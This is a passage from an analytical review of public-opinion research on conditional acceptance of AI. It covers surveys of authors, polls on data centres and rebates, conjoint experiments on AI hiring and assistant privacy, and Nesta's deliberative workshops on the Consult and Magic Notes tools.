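Majorities are much larger when surveys ask about consent. A 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, found that 96% of authors opposed AI training on their work without their explicit consent, according to *FicSim*. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites another Guild finding, that 90% of writers thought authors should be compensated for the use of their books. The Guild has sued OpenAI over training, and authors who felt strongly about the issue were probably more likely to answer its survey.

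Self-selection is an even bigger problem in the British government's consultation on copyright and AI, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that 88% of respondents wanted the law to require licences in all cases. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein note that more than 40 creative-industry organisations had been campaigning together since December 2024, when the consultation opened, yet *Dream machine* treats the figure as more impressive on the grounds that there was no mobilisation comparable to those of the music and film unions. The 88% is good evidence of what organised creators want but weak evidence about everybody else.

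These figures are also weak evidence of the terms on which authors would license their work. An author who would never let AI train on her novels could support a rule requiring AI companies to get a licence, because it would let her refuse. To find out who would sign a licence, a survey would have to specify how much it pays, how long it lasts and whether it covers later models.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared members of the public with academics and industry professionals who work on AI. They asked whether companies should be able to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders:

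| | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 76 AI practitioners | 64% | 31% |
| 212 members of the public | 90% | 4% |

Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find licensing slow and expensive, and that their careers may benefit from easy access to data. Perhaps more strikingly, 64% of them still opposed training without consent. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, mostly in Europe. Even in a random sample of 76, the margin of error on the 64% would be about 11 points. The gap between the groups is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The question also didn't mention payment or any drawback of requiring consent, such as weaker models.

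The public seems to think that artists have a claim on AI output as well as on its training data. For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima and Redmiles (2024) held an AI art competition with 432 laypeople. Participants were most likely to assign authorship and copyright to the person using the model and to the artists whose work had trained it. They also rated their own entries more favourably, especially when prize money depended on the ratings, which is a reason for some caution about any survey in which people judge what they themselves deserve.

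### Payment for living near a data centre

Residents near a proposed data centre, a building full of computers that may train or run AI, are in a different position from artists because the developer needs land and local permission. In return, the developer can offer cheaper electricity, tax revenue, jobs or cash.

Opinion on data centres has changed quickly, so results depend heavily on when a poll was taken. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that support for building them across the United States fell from 65% of voters in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in October that half of Americans opposed one within three miles of home, up from 28% in January. Polls taken at almost the same time can also disagree. In May 2026, 49% of voters told Napolitan News Service (2026) that they would favour a data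 centre in their community. A month later, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a University of Virginia survey of more than 3,200 people, found that fewer than one in five adults would.

People are more worried about data centres raising their bills than attracted by the jobs and tax revenue. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) asked 1,000 adults what would be on their minds if a company proposed a data centre nearby, and 59% chose energy or water prices, 27% jobs and 27% tax revenue. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026), 38% thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, while about a quarter thought they were mostly good for local jobs and a similar share for local tax revenue.

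Promises about bills may therefore win support, and several polls suggest that they do. *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that three-quarters of respondents would be more supportive if developers offset residents' costs instead of raising them. In a Rainey Center poll, 42% became more supportive on hearing that a data centre might bring upgrades to the electricity grid. But people who become more supportive may still be opposed, and Graham and Coppock's work on political polls shows that people report changes in their own attitudes poorly.

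A better question states the condition and asks whether people would support the project. *What's in It for Me?* (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026) reports a poll that did this. For a data centre that used no water and passed no costs on to residents, 43% were in favour and 41% against, so the public was still almost evenly split when two of the most common objections were met. The AI Policy Institute found a similar result for a local data centre with guardrails.

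A Harvard poll of 1,000 people in November 2025 helps to explain why cheaper electricity has limited appeal. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* reports that people who expected a data centre to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. The difference fell by about half after the researchers accounted for beliefs about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that quality of life was about twice as important as electricity prices. Even the smaller difference may overstate the effect of promising lower bills, because people who already like data centres are probably more willing to believe that they reduce bills.

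Residents also want information and a say. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (July 2026), a poll of 2,202 voters for a campaign group, found that 74% would require large data centres to disclose their electricity use and 75% were concerned about too little public input.

In an unusual survey question, the National Security Institute asked everyone who didn't already support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate, given to all residents, would make them willing to say they supported construction. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% would need more than $1 million. The institute calculates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

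Since $10,000 is the median, paying it would satisfy only about half of the non-supporters, who made up roughly 82% of the sample. With existing supporters included, about 59% of residents would then be in favour, assuming people meant what they said.

Northern Virginia, which already has many data centres, offers a partial check on such answers. According to *Data Centers & the Local Economy*, from the free-market think tank AIER, data centres provide 38% of Loudoun County's general-fund revenue, and the county cut its property tax rate from $1.145 to $0.805 per $100 of value between 2016 and 2025. For a house that stayed at $500,000, the cut saves $1,700 a year. Despite this benefit, a 2025 poll by the VCU Wilder School found that most people in northern Virginia opposed additional data centres. They might not connect their tax rate with data centres, or they might feel they already have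 enough.

Direct payments may not do better. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports that President Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired, as payments for other unwanted facilities sometimes have. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) reports that voters sided with restrictions in 46 of 47 local ballot measures in November, although he thinks they were mainly voting about the cost of living.

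### What a demand for payment expresses

People who ask for payment may be willing to agree if they are paid. They may also want recognition, think it unfair that only others gain, or want to refuse and choose payment as the closest answer the questionnaire allows. Each motive calls for a different response from a developer, but people with any of these motives would answer yes to a question like "Should AI companies pay creators?"

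If people treat payment as the price of their acceptance, a higher offer should persuade more of them, and the amount they require should depend on how much money matters to them. Many of the answers to the National Security Institute's question about a rebate fit this pattern. Among non-supporters, the median answer was $10,000 for those with household incomes below $75,000 and $50,000 for those with incomes above $150,000. Richer people presumably need a larger rebate for it to make a difference to them. None of the surveys of artists and authors included a question about the amount, so they cannot be used to test this.

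Everyone Kyi and colleagues interviewed wanted compensation and several refused credit, so a desire for recognition can't fully explain the demand for payment. Someone who mainly wants recognition should be satisfied with credit or a token sum. Kyi and colleagues also cite research showing that creative workers will give up some income to have their names on their work. Lovato and colleagues didn't include credit among their options. A survey could offer credit alone to some artists, payment alone to others and both to the rest, and compare how many would allow training.

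The case for a share in gains is stronger. The 133 artists who wanted nothing for themselves but objected to others profiting support it, because a person who only wanted money would have had no reason to choose those answers. In a focus group that Sagatelova and Becker describe, people similarly felt that others would benefit from data centres and they wouldn't. The 115 artists who wanted part of the profits, compared with 55 who wanted a flat fee, are weaker evidence. Three of the four payment options were profit shares, so artists choosing among them at random would have favoured shares even more heavily. Letting artists choose between a fixed fee and a profit share with the same expected value would test the preference for shares properly.

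Some respondents named prices that were plainly refusals. *Data Center Public Sentiment*, an unsigned analysis of what appear to be early responses to the same question about a rebate, records 141 people who asked for more than $1 billion. One entered a 1 followed by 308 zeros. A strong opponent entered minus one dollar. The mean is useless with answers like these, and even the median is hard to interpret if people can only refuse by entering a number. A box marked "no amount would be enough" would let them refuse without inventing a figure.

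People may also oppose data centres for reasons that have little to do with the local burdens a rebate is supposed to offset. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, 44% supported a new warehouse in their community, but only 26% supported a new data centre. For land with no other viable use, 49% preferred to leave it empty and 33% preferred to build a data centre. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. The institute concludes that people judge those other facilities on their own merits but judge a data centre by what they think of the AI industry.

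When Change Research left AI out of its question, 37% of voters supported building data centres nationally, compared with 35% when the question mentioned AI. This small difference doesn't refute the institute, because by April 2026 most people probably thought of AI anyway. If the institute is right, residents object to the companies, and a rebate for noise and higher bills doesn't address that objection. A pollster could test this by keeping the rebate the same and changing the data centre's owner from an AI company to a hospital or a public university.

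## Choice experiments that trade conditions against each other

A pollster can isolate one feature of an offer by changing only the data centre's owner and keeping the rebate the same. Conjoint experiments isolate the effects of several features by varying them together, so respondents often have to give up one thing they want in order to get another.

### How a conjoint experiment works

Researchers first choose the features and give each one two or more levels. For example, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, described AI systems that screen job applications. Their six features were who makes the decision, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, whether applicants get an explanation, a human assessment from the start and a human review after a rejection, and whether there is an independent audit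 for bias.

A computer then builds two systems from randomly chosen levels, and the respondent chooses which one she would rather be evaluated by. In one pair, System A's AI decided alone, gave no explanation and wrongly rejected about 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, a human decided after hearing the AI's suggestion and applicants got an explanation, but the system wrongly rejected about 30%. The other features were the same. The study recruited 1,919 American job seekers through the online panel Prolific, and each answered eight questions like this.

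Because the levels are assigned at random, systems with a human decision-maker are no more accurate on average than systems without one. If respondents choose them more often, the human must be the reason, apart from sampling error. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) explained this reasoning for political science in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. Economists and marketers use a similar method, the discrete choice experiment. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used one to compare ethical principles and argues that trade-offs make the answers more reliable than those from other survey methods. That is plausible, and researchers have compared conjoint answers with real votes, but the choices here are all hypothetical.

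The simplest result is the marginal mean, which is how often respondents choose options that have a particular feature:

$$MM_l = E[Y \mid X_k = l]$$

Here Y is 1 if the respondent chose the option and 0 if she didn't, and X_k = l means that feature k is at level l. If respondents saw 1,000 systems with a right of appeal and chose 580 of them, the marginal mean for appeals is 58%. A feature that nobody cares about has a marginal mean of 50%, since respondents choose one of every two options.

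The difference between two marginal means shows how much a change of level affects an option's chance of being chosen. Political scientists often report a closely related estimate, the average marginal component effect, which compares each level with a baseline. In *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) recommend marginal means for comparing groups of respondents, because average marginal component effects depend on which baseline the researcher picks.

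The size of an effect also depends on how widely the experiment varies each attribute. If Wang and colleagues had varied wrongful rejections only between 10% and 12%, accuracy would have looked almost irrelevant. A conjoint experiment can therefore show how people weigh one specific change against another, but not whether they generally care more about accuracy than about explanations.

### Safety against innovation

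In their seven-country experiment of December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked each respondent to compare nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Respondents favoured safety over innovation by 12 points, about four times their preference for governments over firms or for international over national rules.

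The 12-point gap understates how often respondents chose safety over innovation when the two proposals had different objectives. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same objective, so choosing between them couldn't show a preference for either one. These pairs pull both marginal means towards 50%. In the remaining pairs, respondents must have chosen the safety proposal about 61% of the time. For similar reasons, Ganter's *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* reassesses what such averages measure.

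Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and these ratings varied much less than their choices. The estimates imply that respondents chose the most popular design (safety, governments, international) 59% of the time and the least popular (innovation, firms, national) 41% of the time. But the average ratings of the two designs were about 4.8 and 4.5, which suggests that a forced choice can make a mild preference look strong.

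Many respondents probably didn't weigh the proposals carefully. Respondents chose the first proposal on the screen 56% of the time and the second 44%, a gap nearly as large as the one between safety and innovation. About 39% also failed a demanding attention check. The main result still holds, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions and attentive respondents had slightly stronger preferences.

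The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. It was also weaker among respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs.

Like poll questions about regulation, these choices between rules don't show whether respondents would accept AI under them.

### Accuracy, explanations and who decides

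Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring conditions for acceptance, because their respondents imagined being judged by the systems. Respondents were 27 points more likely to choose a system if a human made the final decision, and 28.5 points more likely if wrongful rejections fell from 30% to 10%. These two effects are statistically indistinguishable. A right of appeal added about 16 points, a human assessment from the start and an explanation each added 13, and a bias audit added 7.

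These figures give a rough estimate of how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation, a question the British poll on explanations left open. If the effect of errors is roughly even across the range, each additional percentage point of wrongful rejections lowers support for a system by about 1.4 points. An explanation would then make up for about nine more wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. That number is only a rough guide, because Wang and colleagues caution that their estimates aren't exchange rates. Still, it suggests that applicants would accept a noticeably worse system in return for an explanation, but not one that wrongly rejects 20 more in every 100.

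Wang and colleagues tested whether appeals, audits and a human assessment from the start matter more to people when a system makes more mistakes, as they should if people want them only to correct errors. Across error rates, the value of each safeguard changed by less than five points, the limit they had set in advance for a negligible change. They conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, and that a more accurate system doesn't replace a right of appeal.

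This is good evidence against the simplest version of the error-correction theory, but it doesn't prove that appeals are a matter of respect. Respondents may have doubted that an appeal would work at a company that makes so many mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for one. The appeal also had no drawbacks in the experiment, whereas a real one takes time and may fail. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Nussberger and others in which people valued explanations at every level of accuracy but rated them as less important when accuracy was higher.

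An earlier British experiment found much less interest in human involvement. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in December 2019 about systems for processing work visas and parking permits. Half of the respondents read that officials had little discretion over parking permits, and half that they had a lot. The table compares the results with those for hiring, in percentage points:

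| Change | Hiring | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More human involvement | +27 | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Greater accuracy | +29 | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Right of appeal | +16 | +9 | +11 | +12 |
| Explanation, or details of the algorithm on request | +13 | +3 | +5 | +3 |

Greater accuracy means a wrongful rejection rate 20 percentage points lower in the hiring experiment, and a rise from 80% to 99% correct decisions in the British one. These ranges are similar, so they can't explain why human involvement mattered so much less in Britain.

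The descriptions of human involvement probably explain the different results. The hiring systems differed in whether a human or the AI made the decision. In the permit systems, an administrator always processed the application, and the algorithm made between 25% and 100% of the decision. Such percentages are hard to picture, and respondents may have thought that a human was in charge anyway. People may also care more about who judges them for a job than about who issues a parking permit.

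Hüning, Mechtenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Public Perception on Authority, Transparency, and Bias of AI in Courts*, give some support to this explanation. Each of their 2,864 British participants read one description of an AI that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, then rated whether courts should use it. Whether the judge had to take the prediction into account or could ignore it had no significant effect on the ratings. The judge made the decision in every description, so the experiment did not test how people would react if no human decided. People seem to want a human to make the decision but care less about exactly how the human and the AI divide the work.

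Only the feature that Hüning and colleagues call transparency had a significant effect in that experiment. But the transparent AI came from a federal institution and the other from a private company, so participants may have been reacting to the company. Horvath and colleagues also found that a visa system fared 5 points worse when it was developed privately than when the Home Office developed it. Neither result shows much demand for seeing how an algorithm works.

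Horvath and colleagues also included cost, so theirs is one of the few direct tests of human oversight against money. For visas, raising the cost from £10 to £100 per application reduced support by 8 points, twice what the largest increase in human involvement added. For parking permits with little discretion, the same price rise reduced support by 18 points, while human involvement added 3. On these figures, most people wouldn't think extra human involvement worth £90 an application. The one sign of willingness to pay for it was in the parking scenario with little discretion, where respondents objected less to a £100 cost when humans were more involved, by about 7 points. There was no such effect for visas or in the other parking scenario.

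### Which system would you ban?

In 2019, Ehret showed 932 people in five countries two algorithms at a time and asked which should be prohibited (*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, 2022). The algorithms varied in their effects on jobs and in whether they took data without consent, discriminated or were hard to understand.

| | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
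| Takes data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3 | +9 | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4 | +2 |
| Creates jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |

The figures are percentage-point changes in the chance that respondents chose to ban the algorithm. The effect of consent in Chile and the effects of discrimination in China and India weren't statistically significant. The experiment averaged fewer than 200 respondents per country, mostly from opt-in panels, and could easily have missed moderate effects. But it's fairly clear that using data without consent mattered more in Germany than in Chile, India or China, and that creating jobs made respondents in every country less likely to choose a ban.

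Ehret also estimated how respondents would treat particular combinations of features, including an algorithm that took data without consent, discriminated, made choices between humans and money, and was impossible to understand. Even when it created jobs and threatened none, Germans were more likely than average to ban it, and there was weaker evidence of the same in Britain. So economic benefits don't always make up for other faults. This matters for developers who hope that paying people enough will make them overlook the absence of consent. However, the new jobs benefited society in general, and money paid to the respondents themselves might have worked better.

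### Turning choices into prices

Adding a price to the options lets researchers estimate willingness to pay. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works for the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. In each of six questions, respondents chose one of two imaginary plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the provider trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

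Zou analysed the choices with a conditional logit, a standard model of how people choose between options. It gives each plan a value, V, by adding up the effects of its features and price:

$$V_j = \beta_{review}Review_j + \beta_{train}Train_j + \beta_{ads}Ads_j + \beta_{price}Price_j$$

Each β is a coefficient that measures how much a feature, or an extra dollar, raises or lowers the plan's value. The model also allows for random influences that the researcher can't see, so people don't always choose the plan with the higher V. The chance that they choose plan j is:

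$$P_j = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}$$

Willingness to pay to avoid a feature is its coefficient divided by the price coefficient:

$$WTP = \frac{\beta_{feature}}{\beta_{price}}$$

Suppose that the coefficient is −0.45 for human review and −0.04 for each dollar of price. If two plans are identical except that people review conversations in one of them, the formula predicts that 39% of users will choose the reviewed plan. Dividing −0.45 by −0.04 gives $11.25. If the reviewed plan is that much cheaper, its lower price exactly offsets the review and the prediction is an even split. (For a feature that people like, the ratio comes out negative and researchers reverse the sign.)

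Zou's actual results were:

| Feature avoided | Worth per month | Main reason for choice |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | 29% |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |

Respondents named price as their main reason in another 38% of choices. When the task was highly sensitive, the value they placed on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 to $15.24, and the value they placed on avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35. The value of avoiding sponsored answers stayed flat. The most concerned users valued avoiding training at almost $7.

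Users therefore seem to mind people reading their conversations nearly four times as much as they mind a model learning from them. This complicates the use of human control as a safeguard, because developers may need people to read conversations to check what an AI system is doing, and many users would apparently see that as a drawback.

The $2.97 can also be read as payment, since it's the monthly discount that would compensate the average user in Zou's model for AI training on their conversations. It doesn't measure what novelists would want for the use of their books, because people rarely make their living from the questions they ask a chatbot.

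The ranking of the three features is more believable than the dollar amounts, which Zou describes as relative valuations, not market prices. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people directly what they would pay for AI agents in different areas of life. The median answer was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for personal finance or physical health, and $2 for mental health support. Zou's estimate of $11.20 for keeping people out of one's conversations is higher than any of these medians, even though they are for an entire agent. The studies used different samples and products, and Zou's figure comes from a model, but $11.20 probably overstates what users would actually spend.

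### Concern and knowledge

Over 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how providers use their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou also counted how many of five privacy tools each person had used, such as temporary chats, deleting history or paying for privacy. People who knew their assistant's training policy had used 0.34 more tools than otherwise similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using 0.17 more tools.

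Zou concludes that protecting privacy is an information problem and that knowledge is a better predictor than concern. The figure for knowledge is twice the figure for concern, but it compares knowing with not knowing, while the figure for concern covers only one step on a five-point scale. Going from the lowest level of concern to the highest would predict 0.67 more tools. Knowledge predicts better in practice partly because most users are already concerned, so concern can't explain much of the difference between them.

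The direction of cause and effect is also unclear, since a user may learn about the training policy only when she opens the settings to delete her history. All the factors in Zou's analysis together explained only 18% of the variation. Telling users about training could well help, but to test this, researchers would have to tell a random half of them and compare how many in each half change their settings.

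The 60% figure matters more for conditional acceptance. A user who doesn't know whether her assistant trains on her conversations can't be using it on the condition that it doesn't. She may have that condition and not know that the provider has already broken it.

### What an average hides

Conjoint results are averages, and very different populations can produce the same one. Suppose that 10% of people insist on a safeguard, such as an independent audit, and the other 90% are indifferent. When one option has the safeguard and the other doesn't, all of the 10% choose it, and so do half of the 90%, by chance. The safeguarded option wins 10% + 45% = 55% of contests. It would also win 55% if everybody leaned slightly towards it, or if 55% always wanted it and 45% always wanted to avoid it:

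| Population | Safeguard wins | People who choose it every time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% insist, 90% are indifferent | 55% | 10% and a few by luck |
| Everyone leans 55 to 45 | 55% | Only a few, by luck |
| 55% always want it, 45% never do | 55% | 55% |

A company that drops the safeguard could lose a tenth of its users in the first population, perhaps none in the second and more than half in the third.

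The real experiments are just as ambiguous. Safety's win rate of about 61% in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment would fit a public in which 22% insist on safety and 78% don't care. In the hiring experiment, job seekers must have chosen systems in which a human decided about 77% of the time when the alternative was a system that decided alone. That could mean 54% of job seekers insist on a human and the rest are indifferent, or that nearly everyone prefers a human but would accept a system that decided alone if it were more accurate.

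The average can even favour a feature that most people dislike, as Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* For example, 60 people out of 100 might slightly dislike an audit because they expect it to slow things down, but usually decide on other features, and so choose the audited option 45% of the time. The other 40 might always choose it. The audited option would then be chosen in 67% of comparisons, although most people would rather not have the audit. The average is still suitable for forecasting how often people will choose an option, but it would be wrong for a newspaper to report it as "most people want audits".

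Looking at individuals helps, but a few questions per person are not enough. If a respondent answers six questions and the safeguard differs between the options in about half of them, only about three questions test whether she insists on it. An indifferent person has a one in eight chance of choosing the safeguard all three times, so in the population where 10% insist, another 11% would appear to insist. With eight such questions, fewer than 1% would appear to insist by chance.

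Two statistical methods can make better use of limited answers, and either could reveal a minority who always insist on human control over AI. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) groups respondents by how they choose. In an experiment about admitting immigrants, it found one group that hardly cared about a person's country of origin and others that favoured Germans and put Iraqis last. Kirill Zhirkov's method, summarised by PoliSciData, estimates effects for each respondent. Wang and colleagues found little difference by age, gender or experience of AI hiring, but an insistent minority could be spread evenly across those groups.

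Researchers can also ask people whether a quality is essential. In *Position* (2026), a paper on making AI reason more like people, most participants rated accuracy as essential. Over 25% said it was essential that an AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another 25% called this very desirable. Unlike averages from a conjoint experiment, this question separates necessary conditions from attractive extras. But people can call every quality essential without giving anything up, so a choice experiment should test whether they still insist on a quality when they have to trade it against others.

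### How to measure refusal

People who insist on a safeguard when comparing two AI systems would not necessarily refuse AI without it. In the hiring experiment, respondents had to choose one of the two systems even if they would never apply to a company that used either. Every permit system in the British experiment left at least a quarter of the decision to the algorithm. Ehret's respondents had to ban one algorithm and allow the other, even if they wanted to ban or allow both.

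Zou let people choose "neither" but left those answers out of the estimates, so the prices describe trade-offs among people who would take some plan. This is reasonable for comparing features, but it doesn't measure refusal. If a user would never accept human review and both plans include it, she chooses neither and her answer is dropped from the analysis. If only one plan includes it, she chooses the other, and the model treats her choice as a strong preference with a price. In either case, the estimates don't show that she would stop using AI assistants if they all came with human review.

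The sample consists of people who already use AI assistants, so it leaves out anyone who stays away because of training or human review. Even among users, conditions seem to affect whether they use AI at all. When Zou asked users why they declined AI for particular tasks, concern about data was the main reason for personal advice and distrust was the main reason for companionship.

The factors that make people refuse may also differ from those that determine how much they would pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people with more trust in AI were more likely to pay something for an agent, but among those who would pay, trust wasn't significantly related to the amount. An analysis limited to people who choose a plan could therefore miss what keeps others from choosing one.

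A better experiment would keep "neither" in the analysis and explain what it means, for example going without an AI assistant for a year. The model would give this option a value of its own, α:

$$P(\text{neither}) = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}}$$

The most useful questions would offer two plans that both have the safeguard or both lack it. Suppose 30% of people reject both plans when both include human review, and 12% do when neither includes it. The difference suggests that about 18% of people would accept a plan at those prices only if it had no human review, and that the 12% refuse for other reasons. To check that the same people refuse each time, researchers would have to ask each respondent both kinds of question several times, in different orders.

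Choice experiments would also need to include people who don't use AI, vary payment, audits and human control in every combination, and offer some very large discounts. If half of the 18% who refused at first accept human review for $50 off, that half have a price. The other half may have a higher price or none, and larger discounts would help to tell which.

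## Citizens' panels and deliberative polls

In a deliberative study, a selected group of the public learns about an issue, discusses it and then gives its judgement. Members can propose conditions that the researchers had not thought of, whereas in a choice experiment the researchers decide which conditions people can trade against each other. The groups are usually too small to show precisely how many people hold a view. They are more useful for finding out what people mean by a condition such as "human oversight".

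### From a vague condition to a usable one

Organisers usually draw names at random or hire a recruitment agency, and try to make the group resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Participants receive briefing materials, question experts and talk in small groups. In a citizens' jury or assembly, they then agree on written recommendations. In a deliberative poll, they answer a survey before and after the discussion, so researchers can measure how their opinions changed. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) credits this method to the political scientist James Fishkin.

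*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* sets out the usual argument for this effort, that such a group can show what the whole public would think under good conditions, while ordinary polls record less considered views. A more practical benefit is that discussion can make people's conditions for accepting AI more specific. A developer can only meet a condition if it is clear who has to do what, and when. Someone who asks for human oversight in a poll may not know what the system does or what a human could check. In a group, one person might ask whether busy staff would really check the system's work, and another might suggest that managers inspect a random sample, which a council could require in a contract.

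### Nesta's assessment of two tools

Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, tried this approach in 2025 through its AI Social Readiness process. It ran 36 workshops with 281 people on two AI tools for public services. Consult, built by the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), sorts public responses to government consultations by theme. Magic Notes, built by the company Beam, records a social worker's meeting and drafts a summary for the social worker to correct.

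Each workshop lasted about three and a half hours. Participants watched videos about AI in general and rated its risks. They then learned about one tool and the service that would use it, discussed its benefits and risks, and chose safeguards. Each group had nine discussions of 5 to 12 minutes, for a total of 45 to 108 minutes.

The results for Consult come from Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, and those for Magic Notes from Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* The Magic Notes column leaves out 36 people who were receiving social care and met separately.

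| | Consult (144 people) | Magic Notes (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about the use of the tool | 60% | 83% |
| Negative about it | 18% | 10% |
| Think it will benefit the service | 67% | 86% |
| Think the benefits outweigh the risks | 45% | 74% |
| Comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 72% |
| Put human oversight among their top safeguards | 85% | 89% |

For the final question, participants rated how they felt about a tool's use, on a scale from very negative to very positive. This is closer to measuring comfort than acceptance, though Nesta describes participants as voting on whether a tool should be used and under what conditions.

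At least 18% of the Consult participants were positive about its use without saying they were comfortable with the risk. This may be partly because they rated the risk before discussing safeguards and gave their overall feeling afterwards, when some may have imagined the safeguards in place. One participant said that the current checks "aren't up to scratch" and that fixing them would change their view. If others thought the same way, some of the 60% is conditional on i.AI providing the safeguards.

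Nesta also asked participants to pick up to three measures that mattered most to them, and 85% and 89% picked human oversight. Nesta reports these as the shares who thought it a "necessary" safeguard, but the picks don't show that participants would refuse the tool without it. Human oversight was clearly the favourite, though. Nesta described six measures to the Magic Notes groups, so three random picks would have given each about 50%.

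In the discussions, participants worried that social workers would stop correcting the summaries, and one asked whether overworked staff were "actually going to check the notes". Several groups therefore wanted random spot checks or independent audits. They also wanted social workers to ask permission every time, to have another way of taking notes if the person refused, and perhaps not to use the tool at all in cases of abuse. For Consult, participants wanted officials to check more responses when the topic was sensitive, and to record how they had chosen the themes.

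In the discussions of privacy, participants disagreed about how long recordings should be kept. One liked the idea of deleting them after 30 days, another thought 30 days too short, and several groups wanted councils to keep them longer in case somebody needed them as evidence. A poll could easily have missed this disagreement, because all of these people might tell a pollster that they want their data handled properly.

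### What the developers accepted

According to Nesta, both developers accepted all of the public's recommendations. Their replies show what that meant in practice:

| Participants' worry | Recommendation to the developer | Developer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Social workers won't check summaries | Explore features that encourage a detailed review | Beam had added a feature that flags missing topics and was exploring others |
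| One training session isn't enough | Develop top-up training | Beam was developing new modules |
| Nobody asked people in care | Involve them in research and pilots | Beam said several councils had consulted them and it wanted to do more |
| Someone could manipulate Consult | Develop strong protections | i.AI was planning test attacks with academic experts |
| Consult relies on OpenAI | Explore other models | i.AI was testing others but kept OpenAI's, which had performed best |
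| Consult may cost more than it saves | Account for development and upkeep | i.AI gave the model fees for one consultation, under £240, and was considering how to report other costs |

Several of these recommendations were easy to accept because they only asked the developer to explore or consider something, and Beam said it had already been working on many of them. Participants who distrusted OpenAI were promised flexibility, but Consult continued to use OpenAI's model. The training and the test attacks are more substantial, and someone could later check whether they happened.

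Beam also couldn't grant the conditions that participants discussed most. Nesta addressed to the councils its advice on managers' spot checks and on what to do when there is no consent. Beam replied that many councils already made spot checks, which it encouraged, and that the social worker should judge whether a vulnerable person could consent. Even if a developer accepts every recommendation addressed to it, the people who use its tool may not follow the most important recommendations.

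Under Nesta's limits on the public's approval, Beam would need a new assessment if it removed the human check or extended Magic Notes to recommend who should receive care. This is a sensible way to treat conditional acceptance, because participants had said they liked Magic Notes partly for not making decisions.

### Asking after 100 councils had started

More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when Nesta asked the public about it. Several groups said the discussion should have come first, and Nesta now advises organisations to consult the public before deciding to deploy a tool.

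The workshops could still influence how councils used Magic Notes, but they came too late to have much influence on whether councils tried it. With 100 councils involved, a negative verdict would have meant asking many of them to give up a tool that their staff liked, and the verdict was only advisory. Waiting did allow participants to consider results from the pilots, in which 93% of social workers valued Magic Notes and wanted to keep using it. Participants gave these results a lot of weight, and without any pilots they would have had to rely on Beam's promises. But a handful of pilots could have provided that evidence. Consult's assessment was better timed, since i.AI was still testing the tool before a wider roll-out.

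### Comparison with people who didn't deliberate

In November 2025, Opinium polled 2,050 UK adults for Nesta and found that 29% supported the use of AI in social care, compared with the 83% of workshop participants who felt positive about Magic Notes. The two questions were about different things, so deliberation may not explain the 54-point gap. "AI in social care" could include software that decides who receives help, while Magic Notes takes notes that a social worker then corrects. Many poll respondents might have liked Magic Notes after a one-sentence description.

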